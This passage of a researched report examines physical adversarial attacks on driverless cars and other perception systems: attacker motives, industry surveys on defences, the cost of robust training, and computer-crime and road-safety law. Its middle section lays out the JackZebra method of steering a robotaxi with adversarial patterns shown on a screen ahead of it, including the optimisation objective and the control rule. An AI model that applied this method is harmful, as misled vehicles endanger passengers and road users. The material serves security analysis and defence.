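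The team also searched the logs of the phishing detector in which Norton's researchers found altered logos. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 web pages. Two team members went through about half of them until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name in 25, blurred the logo in 23, and cropped it in 20. These techniques are old and take little effort. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove how the pages were made, and that they would have to ask the attackers to be certain.

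The remaining case is a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. Researchers usually measure an attack's cost by the number of queries it needs, and the winners, two people from Kaspersky, needed only 320. But they finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while the third-placed entrant used 608 queries and finished by day 12. An attacker paying for labour might prefer the slower-querying but faster method. In a review of 88 research papers, 27% did not mention cost, and only three gave a figure in dollars.

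Later work has not overturned the 2023 finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradient-based attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a 2026 paper on software that detects network intrusions, still cites it.

These systems are all online, so applying this evidence to roads is an inference. The real targets that Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, proposed in a talk called *Adversarial attacks that matter* are online too: content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers. People profit every day from getting past each of these. Nobody yet earns a living from misleading cars, and a roadside attempt costs more than a web page, so the case for simple methods is probably stronger on the road than online. Simple methods can still fool a model, as when blurred logos confused a commercial image classifier. The nearest equivalent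 on a road is a strip of tape on a speed-limit sign, which attacks the perception system, unlike a cone.

### Eight possible attackers

| Attacker | What they want | Would a misread sign deliver it? | Could they repeat or sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandal | Damage or amusement | Rarely, since nothing visibly breaks | Could repeat it; no buyers |
| Protester | Attention for a cause | Only if people hear about it | Could share the pattern with supporters |
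| Insurance fraudster | A payout after a crash | Hardly; the crash is too hard to control | A few times, until insurers notice |
| Robber | A stopped vehicle and time | Partly, but standing in the road does too | Only in person, one vehicle at a time |
| Business rival | A competitor that looks unsafe | Yes, if it causes a serious accident | Until someone finds the pattern |
| Extortionist | Payment from the company | Only as a believable threat | Until the company updates its software |
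| Terrorist | Deaths and fear | Unreliably | In several places at once, with helpers |
| State | Military advantage or disruption | Perhaps in war, poorly on ordinary roads | Yes, with enough people |

People who smash or burn robotaxis get immediate satisfaction, and a sticker offers them nothing comparable. Protesters might like an attack that made the cars look dangerous, but the cars sometimes look dangerous without one. In March 2026 a Waymo picking up a passenger blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). If a protester secretly caused such an incident and anyone found out, the company would have an excuse.

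A hobbyist is more likely than a vandal to attempt such an attack. The weeks of preparation are the largest obstacle in the table above, but they are part of the fun for someone who enjoys fooling a machine. Hobbyists also like to publish, and a published pattern is easy to copy.

An insurance fraudster usually needs the robotaxi to hit their car from behind, because the driver behind tends to get the blame. A false sign makes the robotaxi brake, which makes that collision less likely. To cause it, the fraudster would have to hide their own car from the robotaxi's cameras, lidar and radar, then explain to an investigator why it had an unusual poster on the back. A passenger could more plausibly claim an injury from a sudden stop, but the company would have a record of how hard the car had braked.

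Robbers don't need to make a robotaxi misread a sign, because they can stop it by standing in front of it. Their bigger problem is getting caught. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that a passenger whose Waymo was attacked felt safer than with a human driver, partly because the outside cameras were recording everything. Waymo also monitors the inside of its cars. In July 2026 it stopped a car and called the police on two teenagers who were shooting gel beads from the windows, according to Ars Technica's *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (2026).

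In theory, a business rival has the most to gain. In October 2023 officials suspended Cruise's licence after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian 20 feet and, in their view, the company told them too little about it. Its owner, General Motors, then grounded the whole fleet of a business that had been expected to reach $50 billion in revenue by 2030 (Fortune, 2024). One bad accident can therefore be worth a lot of money to a competitor. But the competitor would risk its own business and prison for its managers, it would need its staff to keep quiet, and a scandal about one robotaxi company could easily frighten passengers away from all of them.

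Extortion would be difficult for a different reason. Someone who threatens to put up stickers has nothing comparable to the decryption key that ransomware criminals withhold until a company pays. The company can remove the stickers, avoid the street or retrain the model. The threat would be believable only after a demonstration, and the company's cameras would then have a clear picture of the pattern.

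Adversarial patterns would be hard to sell. A buyer would want proof that a pattern worked, but every use displays it in public, where anyone could photograph it and print a copy. A seller might therefore be paid only once. Access to a hacked computer is easier to sell because the seller can keep the method secret.

A terrorist wants to be sure an attack will work and wants people to know who did it. Hiding a stop sign from a car's vision system achieves neither, because a crash depends on who happens to be crossing and would at first look like a software fault.

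States are the hardest potential attackers to rule out. A government can buy the target's cars, pay specialists to extract their software, and use agents whom the victim's courts will never reach, so most of what deters other attackers matters less to it. An intelligence service would also benefit from deniability, which is a drawback for a terrorist. But a government that wanted to cause disruption on ordinary roads would probably do better by breaking into a fleet's software, which would reach every car at once without sending anyone to the roadside. States have more reason to use adversarial examples against weapons that recognise their targets by camera. Doing so could protect an aircraft or a ship, nobody would prosecute, and the alternatives (nets, smoke, decoys) are not obviously better.

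### A robotaxi led astray

Most research attacks aim to cause a crash, but few people want one badly enough to compute an adversarial pattern for it. *Beyond Crash* makes the strongest attempt to supply a better motive. It describes JackZebra, a system designed to take a driverless car to a destination the attacker chooses while the car keeps driving normally. Its designers, mainly from Johns Hopkins University, suggest three victims: a passenger in an unfamiliar city, a vehicle carrying cash, and a politically sensitive vehicle.

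Before the attack, the attacker computes a set of patterns from pictures of the streets in question. Each one should make the victim steer in a particular direction:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\delta_b,\,\delta_s}\; L\big(y^*,\, f(x_{\delta,\delta_b},\, S + \delta_s)\big)$$

The driving network $f$ receives a camera picture $x$, which includes the pattern $\delta$ on the back of the vehicle ahead, and other signals $S$, such as the next GPS target. The attacker wants the network to output the path $y^*$, and $L$ measures how far its output is from that path. The program repeatedly searches for small disturbances to the background ($\delta_b$) and to the other signals ($\delta_s$) that would make the pattern less effective, then adjusts the pattern to withstand them. The pattern should then keep working when light and traffic change.

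On the road, the attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim with a screen on the back. A rear-facing camera shows how far the victim is from the attacker's route, $l_v$, and how far its heading is off, $\Delta\theta$. The software then calculates a steering correction,

$$\Delta\phi = -k_l\, l_v - k_\theta\, \Delta\theta$$

with fixed weights $k_l$ and $k_\theta$, and shows whichever pattern comes closest to it. There are five, for steering 18 or 6 degrees left, straight on, and 6 or 18 degrees right. At red lights and stop signs the screen goes blank, so that the victim obeys them as usual.

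Tests in the CARLA simulator paired each of 13 routes with three false destinations, the nearest past one junction and the farthest past three. The victim ended up within six metres of the attacker's chosen spot in 34 of the 39 pairings with each of two driving programs, SimLingo and TCP. With three junctions, the attack succeeded in 10 of 13 pairings. On one route tested in 14 combinations of weather and light, the attack failed in heavy rain and when a low sun glared off the lead vehicle. A filter that smooths out suspicious patches cut successes from 13 of 14 to nine, though in the four additional failures the victim had already covered at least 98% of the false route.

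The main results have no comparison run in which the lead vehicle drove the same way with a blank screen, so some of the effect may come from the victim's tendency to follow the car in front. However, the victim steered the intended way after about three-quarters of the pattern changes. This success is surprising because Wong and colleagues' steering patches had failed against TCP, whose rules fall back on the GPS target. Constant correction may explain the difference, or the two teams may have used different versions of the program.

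The physical test, with a phone on the back of a model car, was much more modest and did not lead the car behind to a destination. That car was set to go straight, but it steered left by about 20 degrees on average when the phone showed the "left" pattern, and right by 10 to 13 degrees when it showed the "right" pattern.

A commercial robotaxi differs from the simulated victim in most of the ways that matter:

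| | JackZebra's simulated victim | Commercial robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One front camera, GPS, motion sensor, speedometer | Many cameras, lidar and radar |
| Driving network | Public; the attacker has its parameters or a close relative's | Secret, and changes with updates |
| Route | A string of GPS targets | A detailed map made in advance |
| Other people | None | Remote staff, and usually a passenger with a phone |

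The attacker also has to stay directly ahead of the robotaxi for the whole journey. In simulation, some attacks failed because red lights separated the two vehicles, and a real robotaxi can also change lanes. If it missed a turn, it would plan a new route to its destination, so the attacker would have to succeed again at every junction.

An attacker has more reason to divert a robotaxi than to cause a random crash, because somebody could make money from a diversion. But someone who already has a vehicle in front of a robotaxi can stop it by braking. Leading it elsewhere helps only if the place itself matters, for example because the attacker needs privacy or an hour to unload.

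### What could change the sum

The case for worry rests mostly on terms in the formula that are changing in the attacker's favour. Driverless freight raises the value $V$. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, has begun deliveries in Texas with nobody at the wheel. Nobody aboard a driverless lorry can notice a wrong turn, resist or give evidence, and its cargo may be worth far more than a passenger's wallet. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who has to work on victims one at a time needs a few of them to be very valuable and visibly so. Driverless lorries come close to meeting that condition. Thieves could still block the road, but a lorry that drove itself to a quiet yard would give them more time.

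Larger fleets raise $n$, and in March 2026 Waymo planned to be in 20 cities by the end of the year, according to SFist. An attacker could then recover the cost of one good pattern over many more cars. SFist also expects people who lose their jobs to AI to vent their anger on robotaxis. That would probably mean more broken windows, since angry people want visible damage.

Preparation is also getting cheaper, partly because of AI coding tools. JackZebra's code, about 3,400 lines long, is public, and the part that runs during an attack needs one consumer graphics card. In the invented example above, cutting the preparation cost from $3,000 to $50 made a reliable poster the better choice from its first use.

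The profit from an attack can also rise or fall quickly. net.wars' *The Sutton effect* reports on research into three large data breaches, whose cost to society fell between 2008 and 2021. The researchers suggest that chip cards, which arrived in the United States in 2015, had made the stolen data less useful. Conversely, a new way to profit from misdirected vehicles could make attacks that lose money today profitable, even if the adversarial patterns did not improve.

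A state needs none of this, since it can already afford an attack that would bankrupt a thief. A government targeting one particular passenger might accept a year of preparation, a fleet of test cars and a low chance of success. Florêncio and Herley's argument is about why most people escape attack, so it does not apply to a passenger the government has singled out.

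## Do companies treat it as a priority, and should they?

Up to 2023, most organisations that used machine learning gave adversarial examples a low priority. Many of the practitioners surveyed had never heard of them, and those who had usually worried more about other threats. Very few respondents worked on vehicles, so the surveys are a poor guide to carmakers and robotaxi companies. Whether those companies should spend more on defence depends mainly on how much a defence would worsen their cars' everyday performance.

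Surveys in this area cover several kinds of attack. One is evasion, which means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, and physical adversarial examples are a form of it. Others include poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, and model stealing, in which the attacker copies a model by querying it. A company can therefore be very worried about AI security without having considered physical attacks such as altered road signs.

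### What practitioners said from 2020 to 2023

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all from Microsoft, interviewed staff at 28 organisations in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. At each one, they spoke to a developer who built models and to whoever was responsible for security, sometimes the same person. They asked which of 11 listed attacks would affect the organisation most. Nobody chose physical adversarial examples, which had their own entry on the list.

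The team suggested that this was because the organisations had no physical products such as cars or drones. Ten were cybersecurity firms, five worked in healthcare and four were government bodies. The result is therefore not evidence about carmakers. The more general findings are more useful. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their models, and only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, who worried mostly about targeted phishing emails and malware, said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

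*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 83 practitioners online between July and October 2020. The questionnaire described four attacks, including evasion, and 24% of participants had heard of none of them. About 65% called the security of their models important or very important, but this rating was barely correlated with how much they knew about it (0.07). Only 10% to 20% had practical experience of any given attack. It is unclear whether this means carrying out the attack, as the text says, or defending against it, as a figure caption says.

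Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 practitioners at length for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. The interviewees often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. They also thought more about the security of a whole workflow than that of a single model. This makes sense for a car, where a tracker or a map may correct the model's mistake.

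*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of these early studies, with 139 completed questionnaires. Half of the participants thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely, and 17% thought it was likely. Twenty-four said somebody had already got around one of their systems, but only five of them described an attack on machine learning. Two of those attacks were poisoning and three were evasion.

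Two of the three evasion reports concerned autonomous vehicles, in which image-recognition errors had led to dangerous path planning. These were the closest the survey came to finding an attack on a vehicle, but the people who reported the errors doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose, so they were probably ordinary faults.

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 people, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, to find out why so few companies had defences. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place. Interviewees cited short deadlines, the price of specialists, the accuracy they might lose by adding a defence, and uncertainty about whose job it was. One said that a bank would not accept a less accurate model because errors cost it money.

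### A smaller, newer survey

These studies describe companies before the recent surge in the use of AI, and attitudes may have changed since. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 professionals. They recruited some of the participants at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests. The survey is too small to show a trend, but its participants ranked the threats in much the same order as participants in earlier surveys did.

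| Survey | What the figures count | Poisoning | Evasion | Physical adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Organisations that chose it as the top attack, out of 28 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Grosse and colleagues (2022) | Mentions in 136 answers about the most pressing security challenges | 7 | 3 | Not a separate category |
| Kakkad and colleagues | People who thought it the likeliest attack on a neural network, out of 8 | 5 | 2 | Not a separate category |

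The counts from Siva Kumar's study are slightly unreliable because the full list adds up to 29 answers from 28 organisations. In Grosse's 2022 survey, ordinary security problems such as weak access control came up 35 times, far more often than poisoning and evasion combined.

### Why low concern is hard to interpret

People may worry little about evasion because the risk is low, because they don't understand it, or because they see no point in worrying about something they have no tools to fix. The surveys contain some evidence for each explanation.

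The evidence for low risk comes from the reasons practitioners gave in the 2022 survey. Of those who thought evasion irrelevant to them, 11 said an attacker could not reach the data going into the model, 10 said evasion did not apply to their use of AI, and 7 doubted anyone would want to attack them. The argument about access may be correct for a hospital database, but it does not apply to a car, because anyone can put something in front of its camera.

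Ignorance also plays a part. In the 2022 survey, people who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about each real attack, though Grosse and colleagues warn that this may be because worried people read more about the subject. Kakkad and colleagues found that people with a background in security were more concerned, but people with a background in machine learning were not. Mink and colleagues interviewed someone whose company let customers query its models over the internet, and who wrongly believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to use adversarial examples.

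The lack of tools is the best documented of the three explanations. The 22 organisations in Siva Kumar's study lacked tools, and none of Mink's interviewees knew of a ready-made defence, although several said they would use one if a popular software library included it.

People who answer such surveys also differ from those who don't. Of the 1,471 people who opened Boenisch's questionnaire, 94 finished it. Boenisch introduced it as being about security and privacy, which probably attracted people who already cared about the subject, so general awareness may have been even lower than the results suggest. Mink and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving security out of their job advertisement, but the freelancers they recruited on Upwork may not resemble the staff of a large manufacturer.

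Even with more participants, these surveys would record only what individuals know and fear. A company's priorities show in its budgets, its test plans and its reasons for delaying a product. For example, a developer at a carmaker may know nothing about adversarial examples while a separate safety team tests for them.

### What is known about car companies

These surveys contain very little evidence from people who build cars. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, the largest groups worked in healthcare and IT security. The two reports about autonomous vehicles are the clearest sign that any participant worked on them. None of Mink and colleagues' 21 interviewees said they worked on vehicle perception, though one worked on detecting faulty car parts and another did not disclose what their models were for.

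*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) points out that existing cybersecurity standards for motor vehicles may not suit the AI components inside them, and proposes security audits for those components. Before an audit, assessors would judge how likely each threat is by placing the research on it at one of four levels, from theory with no connection to driving up to a weakness that somebody has exploited in practice. Physical adversarial examples have passed the lowest level, since they have fooled cars on sale, but they have not reached the highest because no malicious case has been confirmed.

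Companies' public replies to researchers suggest that they treat each attack as an isolated report. Tesla and Mobileye both answered demonstrations by pointing to the human driver. That is a reasonable answer for a car with an attentive driver, but a robotaxi company cannot give it. Mobileye's other argument, that autonomous cars would also use maps, does apply to robotaxis, but only for permanent signs.

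Some suppliers took the problem seriously enough to study it. Harman's staff computed the signs that fooled a commercial sign reader in the Negev desert. Intel, which had bought Mobileye in 2017, had researchers on the team that hid stop signs from a detector in a car park in 2018. People in the industry therefore knew about the attacks early, but this doesn't show that anyone changed a product as a result.

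### When a hardened model pays for itself

The usual defence is robust training, which means training on attacked inputs. It reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. Raff and colleagues built a simple model to work out when it is worthwhile.

Suppose the ordinary model is right about a share $A$ of normal inputs, and a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. The robust model's accuracy is lower by $z$. An ordinary error costs $c_n$, and an error caused by an attack costs $c_a$. The calculation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

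$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The left side is the ordinary model's expected cost per input, and the right side is the robust model's. Collecting the terms gives

$$c_a\,p\,(A - z) = c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is now what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses on everything else. If $r = c_a/c_n$ is the number of times more an attack costs than an ordinary error, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is

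$$z^* = \frac{A\,p\,r}{1 - p + p\,r}$$

When both errors cost the same, $r$ is 1 and the formula reduces to $z^* = Ap$. With 95% accuracy and a 1% attack rate, $z^*$ is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Raff and colleagues reach the same figure, although their printed simplification drops a factor of $z$ and would not produce it.

They acknowledge that equal costs are unrealistic. A bank can often recover money it lent by mistake, but not money that a fraudster has moved abroad. The table shows the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for a model that starts at 95%.

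| Cost of an attack compared with an ordinary error | 1 input in 100 is an attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.000095 |
| 100 times | 47.7 | 0.94 | 0.0095 |
| 10,000 times | 94.1 | 47.5 | 0.94 |
| A million times | 95.0 | 94.1 | 47.5 |

When attacks are rare, the answer depends almost entirely on $p \times r$. An attack that is 100 times rarer but does 100 times more damage justifies about the same sacrifice. The largest numbers in the table are unrealistic, because nobody would use a sign reader that was wrong nearly all the time. If attacks did that much damage, the company would do better to switch the function off.

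### Putting road figures into the formula

For robotaxis, the share of attacked inputs seems to be tiny. Waymo has had no known attacks in 270 million miles, which suggests a rate of at most about 1.1 per 100 million miles, if every attack becomes public. Suppose, for simplicity, that a car reads one important sign per mile. A robust model that is one percentage point less accurate would then be worthwhile only if an attack did at least 970,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error. If only one attack in 100 became public, the threshold would fall to about 9,700 times.

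Those ratios are large but may be realistic. An ordinary misreading usually lasts a frame or two before the car corrects it, and costs almost nothing. An attacker designs a pattern to work for the whole approach, so the errors it causes are much more likely to get past the tracker and the car's memory for signs. If an ordinary error costs 10 cents on average, the higher threshold corresponds to an attack that causes about $97,000 in harm on average. US transport officials value a prevented death at more than $13 million, so an attack with less than a 1% chance of killing someone would reach that threshold.

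But the comparison changes if the robust model's extra errors also last for the car's whole approach to a sign. Missing an unaltered stop sign is then as dangerous as missing one with a sticker on it, so $r$ would be close to 1, and a one-point loss of accuracy would cause far more crashes than the defence prevented. The average accuracy reported for a robust model is therefore not enough to settle the question for a car. The company has to measure how many signs the car misses for the whole approach, with its tracker and map running.

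The training cost per sign is lower for a larger fleet. Waymo drives four million miles a week. If its cars pass one sign per mile, an extra $1 million a year in training would add about half a cent per sign. A carmaker with millions of cars on the road would pay much less per sign.

### The argument from worst cases

One objection to these calculations is that road safety depends more on rare disasters than on average costs, as the grounding of Cruise's fleet after one accident shows. The formula also treats $p$ as constant, but $p$ could rise a thousandfold in a week if someone published a pattern that worked. The law may require manufacturers to guard against foreseeable interference, whatever their own calculations show.

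Worst-case reasoning is a good argument for preparing before the first attack, but a weaker one for robust training. The worst cases include a removed sign, which no training can help a camera see. Robust training also protects mainly against the kinds of changes in the training pictures. In Hingun and colleagues' benchmark, one retrained detector still failed on more than half of the signs when attackers used two large patches. Worst-case reasoning therefore supports Gilmer and colleagues' advice that cars should behave safely without a stop sign, whatever the cause.

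Raff and colleagues make exceptions to their advice against robust models. They recommend that three groups assess their risks and strengthen the defences of the models most at risk: organisations that offer attackers a high reward, governments and their suppliers, and companies whose models other businesses build into their own products. A supplier such as Mobileye belongs to the last group, because a weakness in one camera system can affect cars from many brands.

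### Cheaper defences

Robust training is one defence among several. Evtimov and colleagues argue for protecting the whole system, choosing inputs that are hard to manipulate, and changing defences as attackers adapt. They concede that some basic security measures are hard to apply to machine learning. An ordinary program can often reject invalid input, for example, but a photograph of a sign with stickers on it is valid input. Patching is also difficult because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

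Hand-written rules avoid some of these problems. A rule that rejected a limit of 85 mph on a suburban street would have stopped McAfee's taped sign from affecting the cruise control, and would work equally well against a computed sticker, a dirty sign or an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues recommend such rules if the attacker can't easily get around them, but this rule would accept a poster showing 45 instead of 35.

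They also suggest checking a random sample of a model's outputs by hand to put an upper bound on $p$. By the rule of three, staff would have to check three million randomly chosen sign readings without finding an attack to put that bound at one in a million, and they would have to be able to recognise an attack. Reviewing the readings that disagree with the map or with other cars' readings at the same place would be a more efficient way to find attacks.

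Such reviews would also turn up faded signs, outdated maps and ordinary software faults, so they would be useful even if nobody attacked. The benefit of robust training comes mostly from the attacks it prevents, so it is a lower priority unless it barely reduces accuracy. A carmaker could measure the loss in accuracy by retraining its own detector on patched pictures, as Hingun's team did with research detectors, and counting how many more unaltered signs the new version missed.

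## Is it illegal to trick a machine's perception?

Computer-crime laws punish people who get into a computer without permission or damage it, but someone who puts stickers on a stop sign never touches the car's computer. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Calo, Evtimov and colleagues asked whether such laws apply anyway. The team consisted of lawyers and computer scientists, including makers of the stickered stop sign. In their hypothetical case, an engineer at a driverless-car company discovers how to alter a stop sign so that a car speeds up instead of stopping. The company's founder takes his own fleet off the road and alters signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign and hits another vehicle, injuring someone.

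US computer-crime law would almost certainly apply if the founder had caused the crash by breaking into the car's software. Calo and colleagues found it unclear whether the law also covers the stickers, and no court appears to have ruled on such a case. The founder would still be in serious trouble, because older laws forbid tampering with signs and endangering road users, whether a person or a machine misreads the sign. The uncertainty matters most for tricks that don't deface a sign or cause a crash.

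### An altered stop sign under US computer-crime law

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Two of its offences, set out in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, might cover tricking a machine's perception. The first is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information from it. The second is knowingly causing "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorisation.

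The access offence does not cover putting stickers on a stop sign, because the person enters no computer system and obtains no information. The Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) makes this clearer. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to search a licence-plate database, using his own valid login. The Court decided that he had not broken the Act. It read access to mean entering a computer system or a part of it, and the question is whether the person was able to enter. Orin Kerr, a law professor at Berkeley, explained in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that an offender "needs to bypass a gate that is down". The Court did not settle whether the gate must be a technical barrier, such as a password, but this makes no difference for a stop sign.

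The damage offence does not require access to the computer. The Ninth Circuit's *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, lists three elements that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt.

| Element | Argument that stickers meet it | Argument that they do not |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant knowingly caused a transmission of information, code or a command to a computer | The stickers send false information to the car through its camera | A sign only reflects light, and on this theory everything a camera sees is a transmission |
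| The transmission intentionally impaired the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, without authorisation | The car now holds a wrong sign in its memory | The software runs as its makers wrote it, and the stickers delete or corrupt no files |
| The computer is used in interstate commerce or affects it | Courts accept almost any computer with an internet connection | Very weak for a connected car |

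On the first element, prosecutors could point to *United States v. Mitra*, in which a court applied the Act to a man whose radio signal jammed police dispatching and emergency calls. Calo and colleagues note that courts tend to read the Act broadly when public safety is at stake, but they think it "feels like a stretch" to equate small changes in a car's surroundings with an attack that floods a server with messages. The medium may matter. Unlike a sticker, a projector that casts a false sign or the screen on the back of JackZebra's lead vehicle emits light in a pattern chosen for the victim's camera, much as Mitra's transmitter sent a signal to a receiver.

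Scholars disagree more sharply about damage. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, argued that stickers on a stop sign could count as transmitting code that damages an autonomous car. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), a group that included two of the 2018 authors, concluded instead in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* that evasion attacks are unlikely to amount to either offence, because they trick a system into a wrong answer without destroying or corrupting anything.

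The two papers considered different situations. The 2020 analysis assumed a customer who sends pictures to a paid online service, so the wrong answer goes back to the person who asked for it. On a road, the car acts on the wrong answer, possibly with strangers inside. But the 2018 paper's broader argument also has a weakness. Its main example was a fooled cheque reader, and it counted the bank's lost money as damage, whereas the Act defines damage as impairment of data or systems and deals with money separately, as "loss". The Supreme Court also remarked in *Van Buren* that both definitions focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files.

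An appearing attack probably fits the definition of damage better than a hiding attack does. One court found damage when defendants had swamped a business with calls and emails, which made its systems less usable. A false sign that strands a robotaxi makes the car unavailable in a similar way. A car that runs a stop sign because of a hiding attack still operates, though incorrectly.

A conviction could bring up to ten years in prison if the offence threatens public safety, causes at least $5,000 of loss in a year or damages ten or more computers. The maximum rises to 20 years for serious injury and to life for a death. The law also covers attempts, which led Calo and colleagues to wonder whether someone who defaces a sign is attempting to attack every car that passes, including those driven by people.

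Calo and colleagues also worried that such a reading could cover too much. Suppose a shoplifter wears make-up that makes a shop's face-recognition camera mistake her for someone else. If stickers count as transmitting false information to a car, the make-up would count too. Theft is a crime anyway, but the same reasoning could apply to a traveller who wears the make-up past airport cameras for privacy, since the Act sets no minimum harm for computers that the government uses for security. Calo and colleagues suspected that most people would see avoiding face recognition as reasonable and very different from tricking a car. Judges have little basis in the statute for separating the two, and they wanted lawmakers to clarify it.

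### Laws that apply without any mention of machines

California's Vehicle Code prohibits anyone without lawful authority from defacing an official traffic sign or attaching any material to it. Someone who puts an adversarial patch on a stop sign breaks this law even if every car still recognizes the sign correctly. Many other places have similar rules.

The same code forbids unofficial signs in view of a highway if they resemble official ones or attempt to direct traffic. This clearly covers a poster of an ordinary stop sign, but less clearly covers a poster that only machines take for a sign. Most volunteers did not take Ma and colleagues' computed images for real signs, so a defendant could argue that such a poster doesn't resemble an official sign. Prosecutors would then have to show that it was an attempt to direct traffic, for instance by finding the program that computed it.

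In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to put something on a road, or to interfere with a vehicle or a traffic sign, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The person must act intentionally and without lawful authority or reasonable cause. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. The court also takes into account what the accused knew, so someone who put tape on a speed-limit sign in a pattern computed to fool cars could not rely on the fact that most people would see no danger in it.

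If someone dies, prosecutors can bring a manslaughter charge. In 1996, three people died in Florida at a junction where the stop sign was down. A jury convicted three young people of manslaughter, and in 1997 a judge sentenced each to 15 years in prison. They had admitted stealing road signs but denied touching that one. An appeals court overturned the convictions in 2001.

A sticker case would be harder to prove. Prosecutors would have to connect a person to the sign, as in Florida, and show that the pattern caused the car's error, since cars sometimes miss unaltered signs too. In 2018, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues urged developers to build systems that keep suitable logs and raise alerts during an attack, to help with such investigations.

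### Laws written with machines in mind

The UK has extended its endangerment offence to cover self-driving vehicles. Section 54 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates an offence with three parts:

- a person commits the existing offence of endangering road users
- this conduct causes an authorised automated vehicle to commit a traffic infraction
- the infraction kills or seriously injures another person

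The maximum sentence is 14 years. Because the offence does not mention signs, stickers or software, a prosecutor would not have to explain how the car's perception failed, only show that the conduct caused the infraction. The offence applies only to vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, so it would not protect people in cars with driver assistance. It may also miss some appearing attacks, because a car that stops for a false sign has not necessarily committed an infraction. The offence does not extend to Scotland, and as of May 2026 it was not in force anywhere.

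The same section creates an offence for the person in charge of a self-driving car, who is otherwise not liable for how it drives. That person must not switch on the automation if the car's condition would obviously make this dangerous. The offence might apply to someone who ignored a coloured film over the camera. If another person dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. This is oddly severe next to the 14 years for the saboteur, although prosecutors could charge the saboteur with manslaughter, which also carries up to life.

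Section 55 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* extends an older offence of tampering with a vehicle's mechanism to cover equipment that lets something other than a person in the vehicle control its motion, and that equipment's software. The change took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Sticking a film like Zolfi and colleagues' on a self-driving car's lens would probably be tampering, but putting a sticker on a sign would not, because the attacker never touches the vehicle.

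Florida's law on licence plates comes closest to banning a kind of physical adversarial example, although it never mentions automatic plate readers. The Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025), in force since October 2025, forbids any material on or around a plate that interferes with its legibility or "detectability", or with the ability to record any detail of it. A computed pattern that stops a plate reader, but not a person, from reading the plate would therefore break the law. The law also forbids any change to a plate's original appearance, so prosecutors would not need to prove that a pattern on the plate itself works.

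| Conduct | Grade of offence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly altering or obscuring a plate (previously a traffic infraction) | Second-degree misdemeanour | 60 days |
| Buying or possessing a device designed to obscure a plate | Second-degree misdemeanour | 60 days |
| Making or selling such a device | First-degree misdemeanour | 1 year |
| Using one to commit a crime or escape arrest for it | Third-degree felony | 5 years |

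Such broad wording also affects drivers who aren't trying to fool a camera. News4JAX's *What license plate covers frames are now illegal* (2025) reports that many drivers are confused about decorative frames and covers, and that a bike rack blocking the number could lead to a traffic stop.

Florida's approach would be hard to copy for road signs. The state can require drivers to leave their license plates unaltered because it issues them. It can't sensibly ban every shirt, advertisement or painted wall that a car might misread, so a law about roads has to depend on the danger, as the British one does, or on the attacker's intention.

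### When nothing is damaged

Someone who merely stops a robotaxi may not have defaced a sign, endangered anyone or damaged any property, so prosecutors may have little basis for a charge. In the Denver eggings, for example, prosecutors doubted that there was a crime because they saw no damage. Waymo counted its lost service and cleaning bills as damage, Stumpf reports. Officials were still investigating in early December.

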